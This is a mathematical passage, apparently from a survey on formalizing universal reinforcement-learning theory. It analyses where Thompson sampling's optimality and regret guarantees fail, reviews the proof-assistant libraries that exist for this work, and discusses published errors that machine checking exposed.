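Write $w_\rho$ for $w(\rho \mid h)$, write $D_\rho$ for the distance between $\mu$ and $\rho$ under $\pi_T$ over the phase, and let $G = \sum_\rho w_\rho D_\rho$. The distance between $\mu$ and $\rho$ under $\pi_\mu^*$ is at most $D_\rho / w_\mu$. Under $\pi_\rho^*$ it is at most $D_\rho / w_\rho$, and also at most 1. Averaging the chain of values over the possible draws gives

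$$V_\mu^*(h) - V_\mu^{\pi_T}(h) \;\le\; 2\varepsilon_t + \frac{G}{w_\mu} + \sum_\rho \min(w_\rho, D_\rho).$$

The term $2\varepsilon_t$ covers rewards after the end of the phase.

It remains to show that the right-hand side tends to 0. The triangle inequality gives $G \le (1 + 1/w_\mu)\,F(h)$. To bound the last sum, we take a set of $N$ environments that holds all but $\delta$ of the posterior weight. The other environments contribute at most $\delta$. Since $\min(w_\rho, D_\rho) \le \sqrt{w_\rho D_\rho}$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the contribution of the $N$ environments by $\sqrt{N G}$. For most histories, $w_\mu$ stays above a fixed positive number and $N$ can be fixed in advance, while $F$ tends to 0 in probability. The value gap at the draws therefore tends to 0 in probability, and also in mean because it never exceeds 1.

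With the notation of the earlier Lean definitions, the statement could read:

```lean
theorem thompson_optimal_at_draws
    (M : Set Environment) (hM : M.Countable)
    (w : PositivePrior M) (μ : Environment) (hμ : μ ∈ M) :
    Tendsto
      (fun k => ∫ ω, gap μ (thompson w) (ω.take (stepsBeforeDraw k))
        ∂(law μ (thompson w)))
      atTop (𝓝 0) := by
  sorry
```

`stepsBeforeDraw k` is the number of steps the agent completes before draw `k`. The definition of `PositivePrior` must require that the weights sum to 1.

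The result extends some way into the phase. Suppose that the agent draws at step $t_0$, and let $X_t$ be the value gap at step $t$. A rival that copies the agent for $j$ steps and then acts optimally has at most the optimal value at $t_0$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[X_{t_0+j}] \;\le\; \frac{\Gamma_{t_0}}{\Gamma_{t_0+j}}\,\mathbb{E}[X_{t_0}].$$

With $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$, the factor $j$ steps after a draw is $2^j$. Ten steps after a draw it is always 1,024, so the expected gap at that point tends to 0. But the phases keep getting longer, so the factor near the end of a phase grows without bound.

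### Why the theorem can fail between draws

Losses late in a phase have little discount weight at the time of the draw, but they matter a great deal once the agent reaches them. Two environments, $\mu$ and $\rho$, are enough to build a counterexample from this. Take $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$ and $\varepsilon_t = 1/t^2$ as before, and give each environment a prior weight of ½. There are two levers, and in both environments their payoffs depend on how far the phase has progressed. For a phase that starts at step $t \ge 5$, let $\delta = 2/t$. The second half of a phase of $n$ steps is its last $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ steps.

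| Pull | Reward in $\mu$ | Reward in $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| First pull, right | 1 with probability ½ + δ, else 0 | 1 with probability ½, else 0 |
| First pull, left | 1 with probability ½ + δ/2, else 0 | 1 with probability ½ + δ/2, else 0 |
| Rest of the first half, either lever | ½ | ½ |
| Second half after starting right, either lever | 1 | 1 |
| Second half after starting left, left lever | ½ | ½ |
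| Second half after starting left, right lever | 1 | 0 |

Before step 5, every pull pays ½.

In $\mu$ it is best to start right, because the expected reward of the first pull is then $\delta/2$ higher and a reward of 1 is available throughout the second half either way. In $\rho$ it is best to start left. This gains $\delta/2 = 1/t$ on the first pull and loses ½ on each pull of the second half. Relative to the first pull, the discount weights of the entire second half add up to less than $2/t$, so the total discounted loss is below $1/t$. After starting left, the best policy in $\rho$ avoids the right lever in the second half because it would give no reward.

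Let $\mu$ be the true environment. Whenever the agent draws $\rho$, it pulls left first and throughout the second half, getting a reward of ½ per pull where it could get 1. It learns nothing from these pulls, because $\mu$ and $\rho$ agree about them. When it draws $\mu$, only the first pull is informative, and less so in each new phase. The squares of the $\delta$s have a finite sum, so even if the agent drew $\mu$ every time, the total expected evidence (relative entropy) from the first pulls would be only about half a nat, which is too little to push the expected posterior weight of $\rho$ below ¼.

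So in every phase the agent draws $\rho$ with probability greater than ¼. When it does, it pulls a lever that gives ½ less reward than the other at each step of the second half. Each such pull carries half of the remaining discount weight, so the value gap is at least ¼. The expected gap at these steps therefore exceeds $1/16$ in every phase, so it does not tend to 0.

The same construction works for other tolerances $\varepsilon_t$ if it is applied only in sufficiently rare phases. So under this discount, no choice of $\varepsilon_t$ makes the theorem true as worded for every class. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean along the steps at which it draws an environment, but not in general over all steps.

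The counterexample depends on the class being small. In the class of all computable environments, the agent would also draw environments that lead it to start left and pull right later, and doing this once would refute $\rho$. The counterexample therefore doesn't show whether the original statement holds for the larger class.

This matters for later work in game theory. Wyeth and colleagues let several Thompson samplers interact in a game unknown to them, where each treats the game and the other players as its environment. They conclude that the players approach an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing policy alone. They cite the 2016 theorem for every time step, but the available proof covers only the steps at which a player draws a sample. The two-environment example does not refute their conclusion, because their class of environments is large.

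### Regret and recoverability

Regret compares total rewards without discounting. Let $S_m(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ expects to collect in its first $m$ steps in $\mu$. Its regret is the shortfall from the best total that any policy could expect:

$$R_m = \max_{\pi'} S_m(\pi') - S_m(\pi).$$

It is sublinear if $R_m/m$ tends to 0, which means that the average loss per step vanishes.

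No agent can guarantee sublinear regret in all environments. Leike cites an example from Hutter's book with two environments. In the first, one initial action leads to heaven and the other to hell, and the second environment swaps them. A deterministic agent loses a reward of 1 per step forever in one of these environments, whichever action it takes first. An agent that chooses its first action at random loses at least ½ per step on average in at least one of them.

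Asymptotic optimality overlooks such losses. To connect it with regret, Leike and colleagues assume that the environment is recoverable:

$$\sup_\pi \left|\,\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi_\mu^*}[V_\mu^*(h_t)] - \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}[V_\mu^*(h_t)]\,\right| \to 0.$$

An agent that has behaved as badly as possible until step $t$ can then switch to the optimal policy and expect nearly the same value as if it had behaved optimally from the start.

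How demanding recoverability is depends on the discount. Suppose recovering from a mistake takes two steps without reward. With $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$, the next two steps always hold three quarters of the remaining weight, so the environment is not recoverable. With $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, the next two steps hold only about 1% of the remaining weight at step 10,000, and their share tends to 0. Leike and colleagues remark that if the effective horizon grows without bound, every weakly communicating environment with finitely many states is recoverable. Weakly communicating roughly means that the agent can always get back to the states that matter in the long run. For the second discount, they give the effective horizon as roughly $-\sqrt t \log \varepsilon + (\log \varepsilon)^2$. The first term should be twice as large, but the horizon still grows without bound and more slowly than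 $t$, which is enough for the argument.

Theorem 11 states that a policy has sublinear regret in a recoverable environment if it is asymptotically optimal in mean there and the discount meets three conditions:

- Every $\gamma_t$ is positive. If every even step had weight 0, an optimal agent could waste all of them and lose up to $m/2$.
- The weights never increase. Otherwise the agent could accept large losses at steps with relatively little weight.
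- The effective horizon grows more slowly than $t$. If it grew in proportion to $t$, a single stretch of exploration could cost a fixed fraction of all the reward so far.

### The proof and its deterministic lemma

The proof first turns optimality into a statement about plain numbers. Let $\pi'$ be any rival policy, and let $d_k$ be its expected reward at step $k$ minus that of $\pi$. The value of a policy is an expected discounted sum, so

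$$\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{k=t}^\infty \gamma_k d_k \;\le\; \Bigl(\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi'}[V_\mu^*(h_t)] - \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}[V_\mu^*(h_t)]\Bigr) + \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\bigl[V_\mu^*(h_t) - V_\mu^{\pi}(h_t)\bigr].$$

By recoverability, the difference in parentheses tends to 0 at the same rate for all rivals. The rate has to be uniform because the best rival for the first $m$ steps may change with $m$. The last expectation tends to 0 because $\pi$ is asymptotically optimal in mean.

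The rest of the proof is Lemma 12, which uses no probability. It assumes $|d_t| \le 1$ and the three conditions on the discount. If the discounted average on the left is below $\varepsilon$ from step $t_0$ on, the lemma bounds the sum $d_1 + \dots + d_m$ by adding up three amounts: $t_0$ for the early steps, $\varepsilon$ for each of the $m - t_0 + 1$ steps from $t_0$ to $m$, and the effective horizon $H_m(\varepsilon)$ multiplied by $(1+\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon)$.

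The idea is to write an ordinary sum as a weighted sum of discounted averages. Let $A_t$ be the discounted average of $d_t, \dots, d_m$, normalized by $\Gamma_t$. With $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$, the identity is

$$d_{t_0} + d_{t_0+1} + \dots + d_m = 2A_{t_0} + A_{t_0+1} + \dots + A_m.$$

For a general discount, $A_{t_0}$ has the coefficient $\Gamma_{t_0}/\gamma_{t_0}$, and each later $A_t$ has the coefficient $\Gamma_t(1/\gamma_t - 1/\gamma_{t-1})$. The coefficients are nonnegative because the discount weights never increase. The averages $A_t$ stop at step $m$, while the hypothesis is about averages over the whole future. The term with $H_m(\varepsilon)$ accounts for the difference.

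With $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $t_0 = 1{,}000$, the regret bound for a million steps is about 11,000, or 1.1% of the maximum. The general bound divided by $m$ tends to $\varepsilon$ as $m$ grows, and we can make $\varepsilon$ as small as we like.

The lemma has two small errors. It allows any $\varepsilon > 0$ but needs $\varepsilon < 1$, because it divides by $1 - \varepsilon$. The proof also splits the sum into one part up to $t_0$ and another from $t_0$ on, so it counts $d_{t_0}$ twice. If $d_{t_0}$ is negative, the printed inequality can fail. Ending the first part at $t_0 - 1$ fixes the double counting and leaves the final bound unchanged.

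### What follows for particular policies

The theorem applies trivially to the optimal discounted policy, so this policy has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment. Without recoverability, even this policy can have linear regret. Suppose the agent chooses once between a reward of 1 now followed by 0.4 forever, and a reward of 0 now followed by 0.8 forever. With $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$, the first option is worth 0.7 and the second 0.4. The optimal policy takes the first option and from then on receives 0.4 less per step than the second would have given.

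The converse of Theorem 11 is false. The slot machine player who pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is not asymptotically optimal in mean, but has a regret of only 20 after a million pulls. Leike notes that the example leaves open whether sublinear regret implies weak asymptotic optimality, which this player achieves.

Leike and colleagues combine Theorems 4 and 11 to conclude that Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of the class if the discount meets the three conditions. The example with two environments contradicts this as well. In $\mu$, a reward of 1 is available throughout the second half of a phase whichever lever the agent pulled first. The optimal value therefore depends only on the step number, so $\mu$ is recoverable. The discount $2^{-t}$ meets all three conditions. Yet in every phase, the agent draws $\rho$ with probability above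 ¼, and when it does, it loses ½ per step for half the phase. Its regret after $m$ steps therefore exceeds $m/16$ for large $m$.

Theorem 11 is unaffected, because Thompson sampling does not satisfy its hypothesis here. The linear regret also depends on how fast the tolerances shrink. If $\varepsilon_t$ decreases as slowly as $1/\log t$, the first pulls must provide more evidence to keep starting left optimal in $\rho$, and using the trick in a fixed share of phases would eventually expose $\rho$. The example therefore leaves open whether Thompson sampling with slowly shrinking tolerances has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment.

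## What proof assistants already contain

A general web search on December 6, 2026 found no formalization of AIXI in any proof assistant. It may have missed a small project, because it did not include separate searches of Reservoir (Lean's package index), Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs, GitHub or the forums. Formal libraries contain many of the parts a formalization would need. Leike and Hutter's theorems about bad priors require programs, description lengths and semimeasures. The convergence theorems for Thompson sampling and Inq require a probability measure on infinite histories and martingale limit theorems.

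### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff induction

*On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) describes a HOL4 formalization of Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program length $K$. Catt and Michael Norrish wrote it with the stated aim of eventually proving theorems about AIXI. Of its roughly 5,800 lines, 254 cover the definitions and the invariance theorem (changing the machine changes $K$ by at most a constant), and 1,250 cover routine facts about strings and numbers.

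The result that matters most for universal priors is the Kraft inequality. A set of programs is prefix-free if none of them is the beginning of another. Each program $p$ of length $|p|$ in such a set gets its own interval of length $2^{-|p|}$ between 0 and 1. The intervals do not overlap, so their lengths add up to at most 1, which is why the weights $2^{-K}$ do too. For the programs 1, 01 and 001, the interval lengths add up to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 = \tfrac78$.

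Catt and Norrish avoid infinite sums by proving, for every $n$, the bound on the total weight of all halting programs shorter than $n$. To get the bound for $2^{-K}$, a formalizer still has to pick one shortest program for each object, which is a small step.

To prove results about bad priors, Leike and Hutter alter a universal machine and then show that the new one is still universal. The HOL4 definition for prefix-free programs rules this out because it fixes the machine's output on every input, so exactly one machine satisfies it. The invariance theorem uses a broader definition, which would be a better starting point.

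Catt leaves Solomonoff's distribution, several harder inequalities and all theorems about agents for later work. *A Formalization of Kolmogorov Complexity in Synthetic Computability Theory* (Lauermann, 2021) covers the invariance theorem and the uncomputability of $K$ in Coq.

The Lean work has gone further. *Foundations of Kolmogorov complexity* (Milovanov, 2026), posted on the Lean forum in February, announced a library containing the invariance theorem, basic inequalities and uncomputability. By June the library also had lower semicomputable semimeasures, with lemmas about mixing them and about when one dominates another up to a constant factor. Domination is the inequality $M_U \ge 2^{-c} M_V$, which limits how much worse a predictor can do after a change of machine. The library's description at the time, *Formalization of Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, described the semimeasure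 layer as still in development and not a finished textbook theory.

According to Reservoir's *kolmogorov_complexity* (2026), a new release followed on November 15. The current description, *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, lists Solomonoff induction among the results. The project also has a script that searches the code for `sorry` and checks which axioms the theorems use.

Another of its results concerns a predictor that commits to a single hypothesis at a time. After seeing a string $x$, it picks the computable measure $Q$ with the smallest score

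$$3K(Q) - \log_2 Q(x).$$

The first term penalizes complicated hypotheses, and the second penalizes those that gave the data a low probability. If "fair coin" has complexity 5 and "always 1" has complexity 10, their scores after $n$ ones in a row are $15 + n$ and 30. The predictor therefore ranks "always 1" above "fair coin" from the sixteenth 1 on. The library contains a proof that the predictor's total expected squared error is finite for every computable source.

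All of this is about sequences that a predictor merely observes. The list of contents includes no actions, rewards or policies.

### From a policy and an environment to a probability measure

A policy and an environment together give the probabilities for the next step, but a statement such as "with probability 1, the value gap tends to 0" needs a probability measure on the set of infinite histories. This measure cannot be defined by adding up the probabilities of individual histories, because those can all be 0. For example, if an agent always pulls right in the bandit environment $\nu_1$, where the right lever gives a reward with probability 0.8, any sequence of $n$ results has probability at most $0.8^n$. This bound tends to 0 as $n$ grows, so every infinite history has probability 0.

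The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem solves this problem. Marion (2025), in *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib*, proves it in Lean for any sequence of Markov kernels in which each step may depend on all the earlier ones. For an agent, the construction works as follows:

1. Combine the policy and the environment into one kernel, which draws an action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ and then a percept $e$ with probability $\nu(e \mid ha)$.
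2. Chain the kernels for the first $n$ steps to get a distribution over histories of length $n$.
3. Check that these distributions are consistent, so that ignoring the last step of a longer history gives the distribution for the shorter one.
4. Give each set of the form "all infinite histories that start with $h$" the probability of $h$.
5. Extend these probabilities to all measurable events, using a standard result called Carathéodory's extension theorem.

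One policy pulls the right lever first, then stays right after a win and switches to the left lever after a loss. In $\nu_1$, the probability of winning two right pulls is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, and the probability of a losing right pull followed by a winning left pull is $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. The other two possible histories have probabilities 0.16 and 0.1, so the total is 1. The two histories that begin with a win add up to 0.8, the probability of winning the first pull, as consistency requires.

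The last part is the difficult one. It requires showing that the probabilities of a shrinking sequence of events tend to 0 if each event depends on finitely many steps and no infinite history belongs to all of them. Suppose the probabilities all stayed above some $\varepsilon > 0$. These probabilities are averages over the possible first steps, so some first step leaves every event with a conditional probability of at least $\varepsilon$. The same argument gives a second step, a third and so on. The resulting infinite history belongs to every event, which contradicts the assumption.

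Most of the difficulty in Lean came from bookkeeping, because Lean treats $(X \times Y) \times Z$ and $X \times (Y \times Z)$ as different types, although a mathematician would not distinguish them. Marion solved this by describing every stage by a kernel from histories up to one time to histories up to another.

Johannes Hölzl had already proved a version in Isabelle. It uses the same space at every step, which is enough for an agent with fixed sets of actions and percepts. Hölzl's result is a measure on infinite sequences, while Marion's `traj` gives a distribution over infinite histories for every finite history that one might start from. With `traj`, a value after a history could look like this:

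```lean
noncomputable def valueAfter (n : ℕ) (h : Iic n → Action × Percept) : ℝ :=
  (∫ ω, ∑' k, γ (n + 1 + k) * reward (ω (n + 1 + k)) ∂(traj κ n h))
    / Γ (n + 1)
```

Here `κ` is the combined kernel for the policy and the environment, and the code counts steps from 0. Unlike a conditional expectation, this definition works for histories that the policy never produces. Marion also proves that, for almost every history, integrating against `traj` gives the ordinary conditional expectation, so proofs about martingales can use either form.

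The construction fails at the third step if the environment can stop. Some probability is then lost at each time step, so the distributions for different lengths are no longer consistent. In Mathlib, such an environment would be a finite kernel but not a Markov kernel. Assigning the missing probability to an added "stopped" percept makes the theorem applicable.

### Posteriors and limit theorems

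Mathlib also has a general form of Bayes' rule. Given a prior on one space and a kernel from that space to another, Degenne constructs a posterior kernel, which maps each observation to an updated distribution on the first space. For agents, the first space is a countable class of environments and the second is the set of histories of length $t$. For a fixed policy, the original kernel maps each environment to its distribution over those histories, and the posterior kernel gives the weights $w(\nu \mid h)$.

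But this kernel is unique only up to a set of histories with probability 0. If the policy always pulls left, Bayes' rule in this form does not constrain the posterior after a right pull. AIXI, however, has to compare actions it will not take. The explicit formula $w(\nu)\,\nu(h)/\xi(h)$ is a better definition because it uses only percept probabilities.

Mathlib contains Doob's martingale convergence theorem, which Degenne uses to construct densities. By this theorem, a martingale converges with probability 1 if its expected absolute value stays bounded. The theorem applies to posterior weights because they are martingales under the mixture and never exceed 1. Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs and the FormalML library for Rocq also have martingale convergence theorems.

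Mathlib also has Lévy's theorem, which states that the conditional expectation of a fixed quantity, given more and more of the history, converges to the quantity itself if the complete history determines it. The repairs to the proofs about Inq and Thompson sampling need a variation on this. Let $X_t$ be a bounded nonnegative quantity that tends to 0 with probability 1, and let $M_s$ be the supremum of $X_s, X_{s+1}, \dots$ For $t \ge s$,

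$$\mathbb{E}[M_t \mid h_t] \le \mathbb{E}[M_s \mid h_t] \to M_s \quad\text{as } t \to \infty.$$

Since $M_s$ tends to 0 as $s$ grows, so does the left-hand side as $t$ grows. This is a short addition to the library.

Proofs about BayesExp and Inq, the agents that explore to gain information, also require facts about entropy and relative entropy. In 2025 Degenne reported that Mathlib had a definition of relative entropy but only a few of its properties, and that nobody had yet proposed adding entropy. Some of this material existed in separate Lean projects.

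### Learning agents

*Bandit algorithms in Lean*, by Degenne and Rauber, provides the closest formal counterpart to the interaction loop. Their successor project, Lean Machine Learning, keeps the same approach. In its *Defining an Algorithm*, an algorithm gives a distribution over the next action and an environment gives a distribution over the next feedback. Both may depend on everything that has happened so far. The library proves that a probability space for the interaction always exists and that any two such spaces give the same distribution over infinite histories, so a proof can use whichever construction is convenient.

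This covers the policies and environments in the Thompson sampling theorem, with a percept as the feedback. The feedback must come from a Markov kernel, which excludes environments that can stop. The library stores the distribution of the first action separately, so its histories are never empty. A definition that quantifies over every history therefore needs an extra case for the start.

Although the framework is general, its proved results are about stochastic bandits. One covers Explore-Then-Commit, which tries each lever a fixed number of times and then keeps pulling the one with the best average. The other covers UCB, which tries each lever once and then pulls the one with the highest value of

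$$\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{2c\log(n+2)}{N_a}},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the average reward from lever $a$ so far, $N_a$ is the number of times the agent has pulled it, $n$ is the latest step and $c$ is a constant. The second term makes the agent return to levers it has rarely tried.

The main term of the regret bound for UCB is a sum over levers, where each lever's contribution is proportional to $\log(n+1)$ divided by the gap between its average reward and the best lever's. The Lean statement includes the best lever in this sum, although its gap is 0. Its contribution would be undefined on paper, but Lean defines division by 0 as 0, so the best lever adds nothing and the bound has its intended meaning.

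The definition of regret compares the average rewards of the levers pulled with the average reward of the best lever. This definition does not carry over to general environments, where rewards can depend on the whole history. There may then be no best lever, so the comparison has to be with the best policy.

In April 2026 the two bandit results were still the only regret bounds that Lean Machine Learning listed. The project's *Roadmap* puts Markov decision processes and value iteration in its second year, and deep Q-learning and multi-agent learning in its third. It does not mention Bayesian agents over general environments. *Discrete Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm in HOL* (Faber, 2025) verifies guarantees for UCB in Isabelle. It describes a bandit more simply, by a finite set of levers, an average reward for each and a designated best lever.

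In *RL Theory in Lean*, Zhang proves that two standard algorithms converge with probability 1: Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action in each state, and linear temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a fixed policy as a weighted sum of features. The proofs cover both independent samples and samples from a Markov chain. They use the Robbins–Siegmund theorem, which extends martingale convergence to nonnegative processes whose expected next value may exceed the current one by small amounts. In *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos*, Yang uses Lean to check a corrected convergence theorem for actor-critic methods, another family of algorithms. Two of the 14 theorems in that work rest on axioms that Yang documents.

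Results like Zhang's do not transfer to universal agents, because they assume finitely many states that the agent can revisit. We can turn any environment into a Markov decision process by treating the whole history as the state, but then no state occurs twice, whereas Q-learning needs to try every action in every state repeatedly.

Theorems about planning in a known decision process are more useful here because they do not require the agent to revisit states. Hölzl built a theory of Markov decision processes in Isabelle, and Maximilian Schäffeler and Mohammad Abdulaziz extended it with rewards, the Bellman equation and conditions under which optimal policies exist. The CertRL project proved in Coq that value iteration and policy iteration, two standard planning methods, converge for finite processes.

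### The missing pieces

Lean has at least a partial library for every area in the table, and most of these libraries build on Mathlib. A project could import several of them at once if they use compatible Lean versions, but it would have to prove theorems from HOL4 or Isabelle again in Lean.

| Ingredient | Closest formal work | What seems to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Universal mixture | Milovanov's semimeasures on sequences | Semimeasures that depend on actions |
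| Distribution over infinite histories | Marion's theorem | Environments that can stop |
| Bayesian agent | Degenne's posterior kernels | A mixture that is itself an environment |
| Merging of predictions | Doob's and Lévy's theorems in Mathlib | The Blackwell–Dubins theorem |
| Optimal policy | Discounted decision processes in Isabelle | History-based policies with general discounts |
| Exploration for information | Relative entropy in Mathlib | Bounds on total information gain |

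AIXI's environments are chronological semimeasures, so the probability of a percept may depend on earlier actions but not on later ones. Writing an environment as $\nu(e \mid ha)$ guarantees this, since later actions do not appear. Computability is harder, because a formalizer has to list all lower semicomputable environments by program and prove that their weighted sum is also lower semicomputable. Milovanov's library has the corresponding definitions and proofs for sequences, but in each proof the semimeasure inequality would have to hold for every possible action.

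The mixture over environments is easier if the class is just a countable set. With `law` again standing for the distribution over infinite histories, the central statement is:

```lean
theorem law_mixture (w : PositivePrior M) (π : Policy) :
    law (mixture w) π = Measure.sum (fun ν : M => w ν • law ν π) := by
  sorry
```

The left-hand side lets the policy act in the mixture, which predicts each percept with the current posterior weights. The right-hand side draws an environment from the prior at the start and keeps it. In the bandit with even weights, the mixture gives the first pull of the right arm a 0.5 chance of winning and, after a win, gives the second a 0.68 chance, so two wins have probability 0.34. Drawing the environment first gives the same answer, $0.5 \times 0.64 + 0.5 \times 0.04 = 0.34$. The general proof compares the two sides' probabilities for finite histories, which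 determine the whole measure.

Milovanov's library contains a merging theorem for the predictor that picks one hypothesis at a time, but not the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. The merging theorem covers only computable sources, and the distribution over histories that Thompson sampling produces is generally not computable.

The special case of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem that the agent theorems need follows from results already in Mathlib. Let $q$ be the density of $\mu^\pi$ with respect to $\xi^\pi$, the factor that converts probabilities under the mixture into probabilities under the true environment. It never exceeds $1/w(\mu)$, because the mixture gives every event at least $w(\mu)$ times its true probability. If $q_t$ is the conditional expectation of $q$ given $h_t$ under the mixture, then

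$$D(\mu^\pi, \xi^\pi \mid h_t) = \frac{1}{2q_t}\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\bigl[\,|q - q_t| \;\big|\; h_t\bigr].$$

Lévy's theorem gives $q_t \to q$. For a fixed earlier step $s$, the difference $|q - q_t|$ is at most $|q - q_s| + |q_s - q_t|$. We take conditional expectations and apply Lévy's theorem again, which shows that the expectation above is at most $2|q - q_s|$ in the limit. This bound tends to 0 as $s$ grows. Since $q$ is positive with probability 1 under $\mu^\pi$, the distance also tends to 0.

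For optimal policies, the remaining difficulty is the discount. The usual proof for Markov decision processes relies on a fixed discount factor below 1, which shrinks errors by the same proportion at every step. For a general discount, the factor at step $t$ is $\Gamma_{t+1}/\Gamma_t$. With $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, this factor is $t/(t+1)$, which tends to 1, so no fixed number below 1 bounds it at every step. The existence proof for the recursive value avoids this problem because it uses only the product of the factors over $n$ steps, $\Gamma_{t+n}/\Gamma_t$.

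## What machine-checking has caught in related proofs, and what it misses

A false claim about Solomonoff induction stood in a standard textbook for years before people refuted it by hand. People formalizing proofs have found other errors in neighbouring fields. In most of these cases, the main theorem was still true.

### Convergence on every random sequence

Let $M$ be Solomonoff's universal predictor and $\mu$ a computable probability measure that generates the data. With probability 1, the difference between their probabilities for the next symbol tends to 0, but this can fail on a set of sequences with total probability 0. A stronger theorem would guarantee convergence on every sequence in a specified set. The natural candidates are the Martin-Löf random sequences, which pass every statistical test that a program can carry out. Equivalently, a sequence is random relative to $\mu$ if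 $M(x)/\mu(x)$ stays below some constant for all its initial segments $x$.

*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, by Vitányi and Li, states that the predictions converge on every random sequence, and their 1997 textbook has the same theorem. A positive limit of the ratio $M(x)/\mu(x)$ would make the two predictions converge. The proof assumes that this limit exists because the ratio is bounded, but a bounded ratio can alternate between ½ and 1 forever. As Hutter explained in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, a theorem of Doob guarantees the limit with probability 1, but not on every random sequence.

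Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, then showed that the claim is false for some universal mixtures. Their example treats an infinite binary sequence as a number between 0 and 1. Let $\alpha$ be a random number that a program can approximate from below, and let $\nu$ spread all its probability evenly over the numbers below $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ begins with 101, then after the first 1, $\nu$ predicts a 0 with certainty, because every number that begins with 11 is larger than $\alpha$. A fair coin gives that 0 a probability of ½. The same happens at every 0 in $\alpha$.

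A program can approximate $\nu$ from below, so $\tfrac89\nu + \tfrac19 M$ is also a universal mixture. This mixture gives the next digit of $\alpha$ a probability of at least ⅔ at a fixed fraction of all steps, so its predictions do not converge to ½, even though $\alpha$ is random relative to the fair coin.

"Precisely" is wrong in the other direction too, because Hutter and Muchnik proved that every universal mixture also predicts well on some sequences that are not random relative to the source. Solomonoff's original theorem is unaffected, because it only claims convergence with probability 1. To get convergence on every random sequence, Hutter and Muchnik left most of the semimeasures that can stop out of the mixture, which made it no longer universal.

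The same theorem lacks the hypothesis that the predicted symbols are the ones that occur. Without it, the claim that the ratio of predicted to true probability tends to 1 with probability 1 is false. Hutter's counterexample mixes two sources with equal weights. At step $t$, the true source produces a 1 with probability $\tfrac12 t^{-3}$, and the other does so with probability $\tfrac12 t^{-2}$. The true source has a 45% chance of never producing a 1. If it never does, the mixture's probability for a 1 at step 1,000 is about 440 times too high, and the factor keeps growing. The ratio therefore does not tend to 1, although the difference between the predicted and true probabilities tends to 0 because both do.

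The textbook also wrongly inferred that the expected squared error at step $t$ shrinks faster than $1/t$ because these errors have a finite sum. A series with a finite sum can still contain rare large terms. Hutter's example is $1/\sqrt t$ when $t$ is a cube and 0 otherwise. At $t = 1{,}000$ the term is about 0.032, which is about 32 times $1/t$.

### A false lemma under a true theorem

Milovanov (2020), in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences*, solved the same problem with a predictor that uses one hypothesis at a time, the one with the best combination of simplicity and fit. He proved that it converges on every random sequence. In the proof, the true source $P$ is always a candidate, and very complicated hypotheses score worse than $P$, which leaves a finite list. Any hypothesis on the list for which the sequence is not random eventually scores worse than $P$ too.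 By a theorem of Vovk's, the rest make the same predictions as $P$ in the limit.

To bound the total squared error, Milovanov bounds the error under each hypothesis that the predictor might use and multiplies by the number of such hypotheses. His upper bound on that number is exponential in $K(P)$, so the final bound is too. He knows of no example with that many hypotheses and hopes the true number is only polynomial. The preprint has two slips here that Lean would reject. It gives a constant as $2^{-3K(P)-D}$, where $D$ measures how far the sequence is from being random, but the lemma needs $2^{3K(P)+D}$. It also states a lemma for the predictions made after 0 to $n-2$ symbols but applies it to those made after 1 to $n-1$. Neither slip matters, because the proof of the lemma covers all of these predictions.

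The version printed in 2024 has a more serious error in Lemma 5, which was meant to hold uniformly for all measures. Milovanov's library, *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, includes a machine-checked counterexample. The main theorems still hold, including convergence on every random sequence and a finite total squared error on each. Some better bounds, polynomial instead of exponential, needed correction, and the library proves them for suitable classes of measures closed under finite mixtures.

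The library also covers theorems by Dinowitz that express the dimension of a set through the Kolmogorov complexity of its points. For example, the Cantor set contains the numbers between 0 and 1 that can be written in base 3 without the digit 1. Each digit of such a number takes one bit to describe, while an arbitrary base-3 digit takes about 1.58 bits. The ratio, 0.63, is the set's fractal dimension. Some of the printed claims about dimension and a related quantity, topological pressure, turned out to be false, and the library contains counterexamples and proofs of corrected versions.

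A third case is less certain. In 2014, Cai, Downey, Epstein, Lempp and Miller proved a theorem about the random strings of a universal machine, which are the strings it cannot compress. For every uncomputable set, some optimal machine has random strings that don't help a program decide membership in the set, if the program must write down all its questions about the strings before it sees any answers. The proof of Lemma 4.3 appears to have a gap, so the library proves the theorem with a modified construction. The authors have not confirmed the gap. Lean can verify that a formal statement is false, but it cannot settle whether a printed proof has a gap, because that depends on what its authors meant.

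### One policy for every state

In *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL*, Chevallier and Fleuriot (2021) found an error in Puterman's standard textbook on Markov decision processes while formalizing his proof that a single policy can be optimal from every starting state. The error is in a step where he knows that for each state some policy does at least as well as a given target, and infers that one policy does so for all states.

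The order of the quantifiers matters. Suppose there are two rooms, and in each a good action gives a reward of 1 and a bad one gives 0. One policy takes the good action only in the first room, and another takes it only in the second. For each room, one of the two policies gets a reward of 1, but neither does so in both. If these were the only policies, the inference would fail.

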